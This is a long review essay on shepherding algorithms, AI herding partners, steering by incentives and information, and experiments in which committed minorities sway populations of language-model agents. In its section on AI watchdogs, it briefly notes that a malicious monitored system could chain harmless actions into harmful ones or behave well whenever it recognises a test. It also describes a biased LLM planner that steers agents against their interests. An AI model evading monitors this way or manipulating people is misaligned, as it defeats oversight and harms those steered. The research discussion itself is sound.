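A guide on the ground sees only part of the field, unlike tabletop players, who see all of it from above. *Modelling human navigation and decision dynamics in a first-person herding task* (bin Kamruddin, Sandison and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with a single-player, first-person game. The player uses a keyboard and mouse to herd virtual cows into a zone in the middle of a large field. A cow runs away when the player comes within 10 metres and stops once the player has left it alone for a while.

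When herding one cow, players first went around to its far side, usually staying more than 10 metres away to avoid pushing it in the wrong direction. Once they were almost exactly in line with the cow and the zone, they walked straight at the cow and drove it in. Players crossed the zone in only one of 360 recorded paths, although the rules didn't forbid it.

The researchers adapted an existing model of how people walk around obstacles. The simulated player moves at a constant speed and only has to steer:

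φ̈ = −b·φ̇ + G + T + Z

φ is the direction in which the player is heading, and b again prevents abrupt turns. G turns the player towards a point behind the cow. T turns the player away from the cow itself, but fades as the player gets behind it, so that the drive can begin. Z turns the player away from the zone.

After fitting the model to 12 starting arrangements, bin Kamruddin and colleagues tested it on three new ones. On average, 80% of the simulated path lay within the range of typical human paths. The model matched people's times less closely, taking 35 seconds on average compared with their 25. This difference was not statistically significant, but with so few arrangements, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

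With several cows, the player also needs a rule for which to fetch next. The one that best matched people's choices has three parts:

1. Start with the cow whose direction from the centre of the zone is closest to your own.
2. After bringing it in, choose the next cow in the same way from where you are now.
3. If two cows are within 20 degrees of each other, as seen from the zone, go to the further one first and collect the nearer one on the way back.

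Suppose the player starts due north of the zone. One cow is 30 degrees clockwise from north, a second is further out at 40 degrees, and a third is at 150 degrees. The first cow is closest to the player in angle, but the second is nearly in line with it. The player therefore goes to the second cow, picks up the first on the way back to the zone, and then fetches the third.

The rule matched almost 80% of the players' choices. Games with three cows have six possible orders, so random guessing would be right only about 17% of the time.

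This rule differs from search and recover, in which players always chase the furthest sheep. This may be because the cows stand still when left alone, so players can leave a distant one until later. Tabletop sheep wander, and a player who ignores the furthest one may lose it.

### Three artificial partners

The same game also has a two-player version. bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, used it to compare three artificial partners. All three steered with the same equation, so they differed only in how they chose their next cow:

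| Partner | How it chose | Whom it trained with |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | The rule above, with a preference for cows that were not closer to the human | Nobody |
| Human-sensitive | A neural network | The heuristic partner, as a stand-in for a person |
| Self-play | A neural network | Other learning agents of the same kind |

The two networks each trained by reinforcement learning for 150 million steps. They gained points for bringing in a cow, lost twice as many if one escaped, and lost a little for every moment that passed. The "human-sensitive" partner did not train with real people.

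Each of 62 students played with one of the three partners, without knowing which kind it was. The researchers analysed 18 rounds per student, with three, four or five cows. They scored how closely each partner's choices and paths matched those of people who had played the same rounds in human pairs. Both scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the closest match.

The heuristic partner behaved most like a person. The learned partners scored lower by these amounts:

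| | Human-sensitive | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, three cows | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Choices, four cows | No significant difference | 0.023 |
| Choices, five cows | 0.029 | 0.060 |
| Paths, all rounds | 0.069 | 0.118 |

Training with a stand-in for a person therefore made the network behave more like a person, most clearly with five cows. But the differences in choices were small, and the study cannot show whether a player would notice a gap of 0.06.

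The partners had little effect on how the students played. The students' paths were much the same with all three partners, and their choices differed only when there were five cows. In that case, students with the heuristic partner behaved more like people in human pairs than students with the human-sensitive partner did. The researchers speculate that some students saw the human-sensitive partner as very capable and let it take the lead.

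### Does the best player make the best partner?

The heuristic partner had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had derived its rule from people playing this kind of game, then scored it on how closely it resembled people. A partner can also resemble people without herding well. In the tabletop game, every pair began with the weaker strategy, so a machine that copied typical beginners would have matched them closely and still lost the sheep.

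The study shows which partner was most human-like, but not which one helped most or which one people preferred, because it does not report how quickly each kind of team finished or how the students rated their partners.

Rigoli and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence. Their learned agents herded better than people in simulation, but when they played alongside people, they did significantly worse than human experts or the partner based on the movement model.

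One likely reason is that an agent trained with copies of itself learns to rely on its partner making the same choices it would. For example, two copies might both leave a certain sheep to the player on the left. If that player is a person who has gone after a different sheep, nobody herds the first one.

Carroll and colleagues found something similar in a cooking game for two, according to the review by Nalepka and colleagues. Agents trained with a model of human behaviour worked better with people than agents trained by self-play, and better than the human model itself. This is a reason not to rule out the human-sensitive herding partner just because it was less human-like than the heuristic one. It may have learned to do what a person leaves undone, which would lower its score for human-likeness. Comparing the three partners' finishing times and the students' opinions of them could settle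 whether to rule it out.

People can also read a rule and predict what the partner will do next. But someone has to work the rule out from recordings of human players, and it may not suit a different task. The researchers are already testing their rule with up to twelve cows and three herders.

### What human strategies offer swarm control

Nalepka and colleagues argue that machines which work with people should move according to simple equations that produce human-like movement, so that those people can anticipate them. A learning program can still decide which agent to chase, but it no longer has to learn how to move, which shortens its training. The equations can also generate artificial examples of human play when there are too few recordings of real people.

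People's strategies may be useful even to a team made up only of machines. The sheep in these games do not flock, and steering such a group by its centre often fails. The successful pairs instead spread the pressure around the whole herd. Özdemir and colleagues' very simple guides also circled sheep that did not attract each other, although an evolutionary search, not a person, found that solution.

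It is less clear whether these strategies would work at the scale of a swarm. Two players herding seven sheep have a much easier job than ten guides herding a hundred. Researchers have begun to study larger teams, of three or four people, in a game set in a desert about 600 metres across. Fog sometimes hides the targets, so players have to talk, use a map display or take directions from an operator who can see the whole field. The most successful teams divided the search area equally.

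According to the review, people may also trust an artificial partner too much if it seems human. A program trained on human data can behave sensibly in familiar situations but fail in new ones, and the person working with it may no longer be paying close attention when it does.

The guided agents in all these games are reactive. The sweeping strategy depends on this, because a player guards only part of the edge at any moment. A sheep that could predict the player's rhythm might wait until the player reached one end of a sweep, then escape at the other.

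## What changes when the guided agents can reason?

A sheep that times its escape to a player's rhythm has to watch, remember and plan. The guided agents in most shepherding research can do none of these things. Many papers' titles describe "intelligent", "learning" or "context-aware" shepherding, but usually only the guide has become more intelligent.

### Smarter guides, same sheep

Long and colleagues describe an early example by Funge, Tu and Terzopoulos, who animated a Tyrannosaurus herding a group of Raptors out of its territory. The Tyrannosaurus could pursue an objective using knowledge of what its actions would do. *Learning to Herd Agents Amongst Obstacles* (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a guide to take a flock past obstacles, while the sheep followed Reynolds's three rules plus a "fear" force.

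The word "non-cooperative" can mislead in the same way. Auletta and colleagues use it for agents that move at random and have no plan to resist. Hepworth and colleagues hope their information markers will help with cognitive swarms, but both the sheep and the dog in their framework are reactive.

In *The road forward with swarm systems*, Abbass and Mostaghim (2025) expect this to change as swarm members become smarter. They note that a reactive swarm can be unpredictable as a group, whereas a designer can shape a cognitive swarm's behaviour through its members' goals. They also warn that most studies of people working with swarms used simulated swarms with little autonomy, so the findings may not apply to more capable swarms.

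### Memory, goals and talk

Strömbom's formula for a guided agent shows what each new ability could do. It gives repulsion from the guide a fixed weight of 1. Suppose instead that an agent remembers its encounters with the guide, and that each harmless one reduces this weight by 10%. After seven harmless encounters, the weight is 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 for continuing in the same direction. The sheep that got used to a robot within three trials may have learned something similar.

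The guide can benefit when agents predict its path. Long and colleagues mention a behaviour Reynolds called "evasion", in which an agent flees from the place where it expects a pursuer to be. A flock that did this might start moving towards the goal while the guide was still on its way round to the driving point. Prediction causes more trouble when the agents can predict the guide's decisions as well as its path.

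An agent with its own goal can be guided if the goal is weaker than its fear of the guide. Suppose a lone agent feels a pull of 0.8 to the east, the guide's push has a strength of 1, and the handler wants the agent to go north. The guide can stand to the south-east, so that the westward part of its push cancels the pull and leaves a push of 0.6 to the north. Sheepdogs do much the same when sheep pull towards an open gate. If the pull is stronger than 1, the agent drifts east wherever the guide stands.

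Agents that can talk could agree to split up. If a flock of 46 divided into two groups of 23 that ignored each other, each agent would respond to at most 22 others, or 48% of the flock. Strömbom's guide succeeded every time only when each agent responded to at least about 53% of the flock.

An agent could also refuse to move when guided. Himo and colleagues' guide could still bring it in by gathering the others around it, but not if the agent ignored its neighbours too.

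### Two agents that know the rule

The following example applies the rules of Strömbom and colleagues by hand. It is an illustration, not a published experiment.

In a flock of 46 with a spacing distance of 1 metre, the guide collects the furthest agent whenever that agent is more than about 12.8 metres from the flock's centre. Two agents, Xena and Yuri, know this rule and do not want to go south to the goal. They might have read the rule or worked it out by watching, since Hepworth and colleagues point out that members of a swarm could use information markers too.

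Xena stands south-east of the centre and Yuri south-west. Each has two positions, one step apart, at 12.5 and 13.5 metres from the centre. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the other 44 agents stay where they are.

1. Xena stands at 13.5 metres and Yuri at 12.5. Only Xena counts as a stray, so the guide runs towards her.
2. When the guide is 6 metres from Xena, she steps in and Yuri steps out.
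3. The guide turns and runs towards Yuri. When it is 6 metres from him, they swap again.

The two agents' outer positions are about 19 metres apart, so the guide runs back and forth over roughly 7 metres, turning about every five steps. It never reaches either agent or starts to drive. The agents don't need to talk, because both can see the guide and know when to swap.

The guide is also on the wrong side of the flock, so in the full model the other 44 would retreat from it, away from the goal, and Xena and Yuri would have to adjust their timing to keep up. If Xena and Yuri had strayed to the north instead, the guide's attempts to collect them would have pushed the flock towards the goal.

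One agent could do this alone by standing still beyond the threshold, as a broken robot would, but it would have to tolerate the guide being 3 metres away. With two agents, neither has to let the guide come that close.

The guide is fast enough and can see every agent, the ground is open, and most of the flock stays together. Xena and Yuri do break the assumption that agents flee directly away from the guide. Erratic agents break it too, but their errors have no purpose and partly cancel out. The more important assumption here is that a stray has drifted off for reasons unrelated to the guide's rule. When agents choose their positions because of that rule, the guide can no longer judge what the flock needs from the agents' distance from the centre.

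Some changes to the guide help more than others:

- **Changing the threshold** does not help. Xena and Yuri can both stand beyond any threshold and take turns being the furthest.
- **Choosing at random** between collecting and driving helps only if the guide keeps to its choice for a while. The driving point is on the far side of the flock, about 20 steps away by a route around it, so a guide that chose afresh at every step would dither. Even if it kept to each choice for 50 steps, it might undo during collecting what it had achieved during driving. It would have to drive much more often than it collected, and might lose agents that had strayed by accident.
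- **Ignoring strays on the goal side** defeats this version of the trick. The two agents would have to move to the sides or the back, where chasing them does less harm or even helps.
- **Giving up on persistent strays** lets the guide deliver the other 44, or 96% of the flock. That meets Lama and di Bernardo's 95% standard for herdability but not their usual 99%. It also teaches the agents that anyone who strays often enough can leave.

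A larger group could exploit the last rule. If the guide gives up on an agent after chasing it three times, all 46 agents could stray twice each, and the guide would make 92 chases without giving up on any of them. A second guide that only drives would be harder to distract because it would keep driving whatever the strays did.

Keeping the guide's rule secret doesn't solve the problem if the agents can learn the rule by watching. The guide needs a rule that works reasonably well even when the agents know it. Choosing one is a problem in game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others will do.

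### Leading instead of frightening

Agents that can plan have more reason to look for ways around the guide if they fear it than if they benefit from cooperating with it. Strömbom and colleagues compare their 2026 guide, which herds agents only when it can't lead them, with ants that lead some nestmates to a new nest and carry others. They suggest that teaching animals to follow a robot may sometimes be easier than forcing them to move, and would cause less stress.

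Simulated followers are attracted to the guide because the programmer made them that way. Reasoning agents would need a motive to follow it, such as a reward or useful information.

### Steering by incentives

In *Swarms can be rational*, Kaminka (2025) shows how robots that each pursue their own reward can serve a shared goal. His examples include robots that search for items and carry them back to a nest. When two robots are about to collide, one may need to back off, but neither can see how its choice affects the total collected.

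Kaminka gives each robot a reward it can calculate locally. The reward depends on how quickly the robots resolve the collision, how much working time the robot gains, and an estimate of how its choice affects the others. Because of this estimate, a robot that learns to increase its own reward also improves the group's result. Experiments over 15 years used real and simulated robots that did not communicate with their neighbours.

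The robots learned only how to handle collisions, and their designer could choose their rewards. A handler could not choose the rewards of a rival's robots, or of agents that already have goals.

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, instead change the consequences of people's choices. They place bots in a social network whose ordinary members play the Prisoner's Dilemma. A member who cooperates loses an amount c to give a neighbour a larger benefit b. Everyone does better if all cooperate, but each member can avoid this loss by defecting. Members occasionally copy a neighbour, and are more likely to copy one who is doing well.

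The bots never change their behaviour. "Tit-for-tat" bots cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while "neutral" bots give nothing to either. For a network in which everyone has k neighbours, Fu and colleagues' general formula reduces to

p* = (k·c − b) / [(k − 1)·(c + s)]

Here p* is the smallest share of bots that makes cooperation more common than defection in the long run, and s is how much better a bot treats a cooperator than a defector. The formula applies when the network needs help, that is, when k·c is greater than b. With four neighbours each, it gives:

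| Cost of cooperating, as a share of the benefit | Tit-for-tat bots needed | Neutral bots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2/7 | 5% | 17% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3/4 | 67% | 89% |

Making the bots more influential can reduce the number needed. In the first row, doubling s for the tit-for-tat bots reduces the share needed from 4.8% to 2.8%. Fu and colleagues leave open how to balance this reduction against the downsides of stronger influence.

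Adding more bots eventually reduces cooperation. In simulations with 800 positions and the costs in the first row, cooperation was highest when bots filled about 40–50% of the network, a far larger share than one dog among a hundred sheep. A moderate number of bots protects cooperators by separating them from defectors, which is why even neutral bots help. Too many bots also separate cooperators from each other and stop cooperation from spreading.

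The ordinary members don't reason either; they copy success without knowing what caused it. Suppose a member could calculate its immediate payoff when cooperation has a cost of 2 and a benefit of 7. Defecting would save it 2 for each ordinary neighbour, and cooperating would earn it 5 more from each tit-for-tat bot. With one bot and three ordinary neighbours, it would gain more by defecting (6 against 5). With two bots and two ordinary neighbours, it would gain more by cooperating (10 against 4).

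If bots filled 5% of the network at random, only about 1% of members would have two or more bots as neighbours. At 45%, about 61% would. So a share of bots large enough to tip a population of imitators would persuade very few of these calculating members, although members who also thought about the future might cooperate for other reasons. Fu and colleagues did try language models, but as the bots, so once again only the guides became smarter.

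### Steering by information

In *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He et al., 2025), the guided agents do reason. They decide one after another whether to visit a new restaurant, without knowing if it is good. Each gets a private recommendation that may be wrong, sees what everyone before them did, and combines the two according to the rules of probability.

A planner controls how accurate each recommendation about a restaurant is, but it can't lie and doesn't know whether the restaurant is good. The agents know how accurate their recommendations are. An "altruistic" planner wants them to choose correctly, while a "biased" one wants them to visit the restaurant whether or not it is good.

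The biased planner can succeed by making a recommendation less accurate. Suppose that, judging by earlier visitors, the restaurant has a 65% chance of being good, and the next agent receives a negative recommendation:

| Accuracy of the recommendation | Chance that the restaurant is good, after a negative recommendation | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 44% | Stays away |
| 64% | 51% | Visits |

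At 64% accuracy, the agent visits regardless of the recommendation. Later agents therefore learn nothing new from the visit and face the same 65% chance. If the planner keeps the accuracy at 64%, they all visit too. Economists call this an information cascade. Its role is similar to that of cohesion in a flock, because influencing one agent also affects those that respond to it.

The planner sometimes puts effort into making recommendations more accurate instead of blurring the information. It may do this when opinion is only slightly in its favour, to strengthen that opinion, or when opinion is against it, as a last attempt to change the agents' minds. The altruistic planner puts in the most effort when opinion is evenly divided and none when opinion is already strong.

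Arghal and colleagues calculated the planners' best strategies and ran simulations in which language models played the planner and the agents. When the biased planner favored the wrong choice, it reduced the agents' welfare by 40–50%. An altruistic planner always raised welfare compared with leaving the recommendations alone.

Knowing the planner's strategy doesn't help an individual agent the way it helped Xena and Yuri. The planner has no secret knowledge of the restaurant, so its choice of accuracy reveals nothing about it, and visiting is each agent's best guess. The agents could resist as a group if the first few agreed to follow their own recommendations so that later agents could learn from them. This might leave the first few somewhat worse off, so they would have to care about the agents who come later.

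### AI watchdogs

*Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* (Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley, 2018) proposes using shepherding to oversee AI systems that keep learning after release, since the tests they passed beforehand may no longer be valid. "Watchdog" AIs surround such a system. Despite their name, the watchdogs are the flock in this design. A separate "shepherd" AI guides them, and a person may supervise the shepherd.

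Each watchdog checks the system's actions against a set of rules and can block an action or shut the system down. For a self-driving car, a strict rule might be a speed limit near a school, and a flexible one might be to turn gently enough for the passengers' comfort. The watchdog also tests the system with invented situations while the system's outputs are disconnected from the real world.

There are far too many possible situations to test them all, so the watchdogs search different areas for bad behaviour. The shepherd directs the search by adjusting each watchdog's settings. Unlike a sheepdog, which affects many sheep at once from wherever it stands, this shepherd can influence each watchdog separately.

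Here both the guide and the guided agents are intelligent. But the watchdogs are built to cooperate and accept changes to their settings, so the problem of agents that resist doesn't arise. Abbass and colleagues did not build the system, and they left the shepherd's detailed design for later.

They also see no easy way to detect when a series of harmless actions adds up to a harmful one, because checking every combination could overwhelm the watchdogs. A malicious system might exploit this, and it might also behave well whenever it recognised a test, much as Xena and Yuri exploit what they know about the guide. A human supervisor could help but would be much slower than the machines.

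*Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers the general idea of using AI agents to monitor other agents. It calls the approach promising, because people cannot keep up with the agents' speed and scale, but warns that the monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor. If monitoring leads people to rely more on AI agents, a failure could also do more damage.

### Why not just tell them?

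The main argument for shepherding is still that the handler only has to direct the guide. In 2014, Strömbom and colleagues suggested shepherding as a simpler alternative to building leaders into a robot swarm for tasks such as bringing the robots back to base. They also suggested that a robot could herd people to the exits of a smoke-filled room, since people who can't see well tend to copy each other.

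One objection to the last example is that people understand speech. Somebody who hears that the exit is on the left can go there without a robot behind them, tell others, and warn everyone if the door is locked. In shepherding, the group has no comparable way to correct the guide. The objection also applies to AI agents that understand instructions. A handler who can communicate with them could tell them the goal and let them work out how to reach it.

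Shepherding is still worth considering for agents that can't hear an order or won't obey it. But agents that understand an order and reject it have the most reason to outwit a guide. So a crowd that can't hear orders over an alarm is probably a better candidate than a rival's intelligent robots.

There is also a moral objection to shepherding people. Moving them by triggering their reactions, without telling them what is happening or why, treats them as things to be steered rather than as people who can judge reasons for themselves. On this view, it is manipulation even if they end up somewhere good. The objection has little force for simple robots, which have no judgement to bypass, but it is more serious for people and would be for any AI system whose own choices deserved respect.

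Indirect steering can be reasonable when it is open and harmless. A rope barrier guides a queue, for example, and anyone can see what it is for. It can also be reasonable in an emergency, which may leave no time to explain. But openness alone does not answer the objection. The biased planner in *Steering the Herd* hides nothing about the accuracy of its recommendations, and the agents can still end up much worse off. Besides openness, the agents would need a say in the goal, or at least the freedom to refuse it.

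## Can a few agents steer a population of language-model agents?

Agents built on language models can remember, reason and talk, and researchers have begun to test whether a few of them can sway a large group. In these experiments, the few agents try to shift the group's opinions and conventions rather than its physical position, so the group "moves" when its members change their answers.

Most of the experiments use committed agents, which give the same answer whatever the others do. A guide, by contrast, watches the group and keeps repositioning itself. Committed agents also influence others by attraction, so they have more in common with a leader than with a sheepdog. None of the experiments puts language-model agents in the sheep's place in a herding task, so the results can be compared with shepherding but don't test it.

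### One round of the naming game

The naming game models how a group settles on a word without anyone deciding for the group. At each step, two random members each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language-model agents play this game. Both agents gain 100 points if their names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. It is prompted to collect as many points as possible but is not told that it belongs to a group.

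Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, start with empty memories and can each choose the name Q or M. Ann picks Q, Bob picks M, and both lose 50 points. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 70B responds to a memory of one such failure. In the next round, Ann would pick M 95% of the time and Bob would pick Q more than 99% of the time. If they met again straight away, they would probably swap choices and lose another 50 points each.

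After that second failure, Ann would pick M 55% of the time and Bob 85%, so they would agree on M about 47% of the time and on Q about 7%. Yet agents with empty memories pick the two names almost equally often. The preference for M comes from how the model reacts to its history, so testing a single agent with no history would not reveal it.

In the real game, partners keep changing, and a name that wins a few early rounds spreads. With ten names to choose from, populations of 24 agents agreed on one within about 15 rounds per agent, though those using the older Llama 2 took longer. When the only names were Q and M, agents settled on M in all 40 populations with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

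### How many committed agents does it take?

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one name and added committed agents that always used the other. They looked for the smallest number that would bring everyone round:

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
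| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any encouragement, which is why their figure is zero. At the other extreme, 16 agents out of 24 are a majority. Experiments with people have put the threshold at 25%. The 2% figure comes from only three runs, with a shorter memory, while the other models had ten runs each.

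Below the threshold, the population ended up in a mixed state, with the committed agents still using their own name. So a committed minority that is even slightly too small fails to change the convention at all.

Opinions can tip in a similar way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave agents two opposing positions and showed each agent what all the others currently supported. The agents had no memory and earned nothing for agreeing. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, one formula fitted almost all the choices:

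P = ½·{1 + tanh[β·(m + h)]}

P is the chance that an agent picks the first position. That position's lead, m, runs from −1 (nobody supports it) to 1 (everybody does). The bias h is the model's own leaning, and the "majority force" β is how strongly agents follow the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

If 60% of a group supports the first position, m is 0.2. With no bias and β = 1, an agent picks that position about 60% of the time, so the lead doesn't grow. With β = 2, the probability rises to 69%, and the majority keeps growing.

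A population whose members are biased toward one position can still get stuck on the other if the bias is below about 0.27 when β is 2, or about 0.43 when β is 3. Within these limits, either position can last once most agents hold it, and a group of stubborn agents can push the population from one to the other. The population then stays there after they leave, even though no agent remembers them. About 60% of the pairs fell in this range for Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

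Steering the population sometimes took many stubborn agents. In the main example, 35 joined 50 ordinary agents, although in some cases fewer than 10% were enough. When the bias was too strong, even large numbers of stubborn agents didn't help. On renewable energy, 225 joined 50 ordinary agents, but the population went back to its original opinion once the stubborn agents had gone.

### Committed agents that only prevent agreement

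*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, October 2026) found hardly any steering. Dhayalkar asked eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, how likely a claim was to be true, told them another agent's estimate, and recorded how they revised their own. The claims included facts, open questions and popular myths, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory.

Dhayalkar turned 73,080 of these exchanges into an update rule for each model and ran the rules in simulated populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Committed agents held their belief in a claim at 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising their share from zero to 10% moved the population's final average by at most 0.15. But far fewer populations reached agreement:

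| Model | Runs reaching agreement, no committed agents | Runs reaching agreement, 10% committed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 83.3% |

Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents break up a population instead of winning it over. The Qwen2.5 3B populations did not split into two opposing camps more often than before, so their beliefs were apparently more spread out.

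Some of this may come from how the study measures agreement. A population counts as agreeing if the standard deviation of its beliefs is below 0.12, and the paper's main text does not say whether this includes the committed agents. Suppose it does, and that the other 90% of agents all hold exactly the same belief, x. The standard deviation is then

√(0.1 × 0.9) × (0.95 − x) = 0.3 × (0.95 − x)

At x = 0.5 this is 0.135, so the population fails the test even though every ordinary agent agrees. The same happens whenever x is below 0.55. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, the two models with the smallest drops, also had the highest final averages of the six models when the study used neutral wording, which fits this explanation.

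It probably isn't the whole explanation. Llama's populations ended with high belief in true claims, so committed agents at 0.95 would add little to the spread, yet no run reached agreement. Steering is also difficult because a committed agent can push some listeners in the wrong direction. When two estimates were at least 0.30 apart, between 5% and 24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the other agent's estimate.

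### Does it matter who talks to whom?

Dhayalkar also varied which agents could talk to each other. The number of connections and how well they linked the population explained essentially none of the variation in the population's final average belief. In real groups of 12 agents, changing the connections moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

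In the same month, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They simulated the naming game with 1,000 to 100,000 agents, which chose between two words, such as "tall" and "short", using rules extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. In some populations, any two agents could meet. In others, each agent had only a few permanent contacts, or most agents had a few and a small number of "hubs" had many.

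The position of the committed agents made a large difference. In populations of 10,000 with pronounced hubs, the median share needed to overturn a word was:

- 3% if the committed agents occupied the hubs
- 16% if they were in random positions
- 35% if they had the fewest contacts.

Hubs were never a worse place for them than random positions, whichever model or word pair the researchers tried.

When the agents were placed at random, the effect of the network depended on the model. They had to make up 17% of a GPT-4o population to overturn its preferred word when any agent could meet any other, but only 12% when each agent had four contacts. The share needed also fell for Phi-4, from 29% to 13%, but rose for Llama, from 24% to 31%.

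The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly measured different things. Dhayalkar's result concerns where a population ends up, and Passaro and colleagues found much the same about that. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o. In one, "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs when any agent could meet any other, but "short" won at least 94.5% when each agent had four contacts. Otherwise, the network mainly affected how long agreement took, by a factor of up to 12, and how many committed agents were needed to overturn it.

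The tasks also differ. The naming game rewards agents for matching, and neither word is true or false, so an established word tends to persist until enough agents abandon it. An agent judging whether goldfish forget things gets no reward for agreeing, and its model's own leaning affects every exchange, so committed agents have to work against that leaning continuously.

The two studies share no models, and most of Dhayalkar's were much smaller, so the choice of model could matter too. But it can't be the only reason for the conflict, because in the conformity experiments Gemma 3 27B could be tipped permanently on one topic but not on renewable energy. The task and the measure therefore probably explain most of the conflict. Running Dhayalkar's models through the naming game would show how much the choice of model explains.

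Both studies used rules measured from the models, because querying a live model for every agent would cost too much. Dhayalkar checked the rules against real groups of 12 agents, and the rules used by Passaro's team had already passed a similar check. Neither check shows how a live population of 10,000 would respond to a committed minority.

### Stronger models have more influence

Agents can also be influential without being told to be stubborn. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models from the same family in one naming game. The Claude version had eight agents running each of Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent's 20-entry memory started out filled with a meaningless five-letter label, a different one for each model. One agent spoke at a time, and only the listener's memory changed. The prompt included no reward and no request to agree.

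The researchers ran 108 trials in each of seven model families, including GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen 3.5. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest model's. With only two models, the larger one's label won 67% of trials for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude and 83% for Qwen 3.5.

In typical three-model trials, all the agents first drifted towards a mixture of the labels, and only then did the whole population settle on the strongest model's. So the stronger model's label doesn't win because that model sticks to it throughout. Minegishi and colleagues found that larger models more consistently repeat whatever label is most common in their memory. A smaller model with the same memory does this less consistently, so its own label gradually drops out of the conversation. The researchers suspect that larger models are more consistent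 because they are better at picking up patterns in a prompt.

In a mix of three models of nearly the same size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, close to an even split. A gap in capability therefore seems to matter more than which company built the model. The study didn't include committed agents, so it doesn't show whether a few weak but committed agents could hold out against a stronger majority.

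### What happens as the group grows

Larger groups can have different preferences from smaller ones, even when every member runs the same model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents played the naming game with pairs of words linked to social stereotypes. Interaction sometimes strengthened the preference agents had individually, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a new one. For example, Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

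Chance also mattered less in larger groups. In a small group, early luck can lead the agents to agree on either word. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". A test with a handful of agents can therefore be misleading about what a thousand will do.

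Size can also stop a group from agreeing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, used two options with nothing to choose between them, and showed each agent everybody else's current choice. Without a bias, the formula for an agent's choice has only one setting, β. The researchers found that a group reliably becomes unanimous only when

β > ½·ln N

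where N is the number of agents and ln is the natural logarithm. A group of 30 needs a majority force of about 1.7, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. But for most models the force weakens as the group grows, so at some size it drops below what the group needs. Past that point, the expected time to reach unanimity grows exponentially.

The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had well above the required force at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In one simulation, 150 Llama 3 agents had an average of ten updates each to agree, and the researchers split them by opinion whenever they failed. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree. One group of 25 quickly became unanimous.

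The final version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, appeared in 2026. A university press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares the limits with "Dunbar's number", the 150 to 200 relationships a person can supposedly maintain. The comparison is loose because people did not do the same task.

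Populations of 100,000 usually reach agreement in the naming game despite these limits, probably because each player's task stays the same however large the population is. A player deals with one partner at a time and remembers only five rounds. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, each agent has to respond to a list of every other agent's choice, and its tendency to follow the majority weakens as the list gets longer. The researchers ruled out a simple failure to count as the cause.

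Even there, large Llama populations failed to agree when any two agents could meet, and got stuck between "old" and "young". Passaro and colleagues found that giving each agent four permanent contacts led to agreement in every run. Reshuffling the contacts before each round made the populations get stuck again, so the agents apparently needed stable contacts to agree locally before the whole population could agree.

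### How this compares with shepherding

Some of what shepherding assumes about a flock has a counterpart in these populations:

| In shepherding | Closest counterpart | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Agents move towards their neighbours | Agents adopt the majority's answer | The tendency often weakens in large groups, and some agents move away from another's view |
| Agents flee from the guide | None, since committed agents work by attraction | Some agents do move away, but nobody has used this to steer them |
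| The guide watches the group and adjusts | None, since committed agents ignore the group | A blind minority can still tip a population if it is large enough |
| The ground is open | Any agent can talk to any other | A sparse network can slow agreement and change how many committed agents are needed |
| All agents respond alike | All agents use the same model | In mixed groups, the stronger model's label usually wins |

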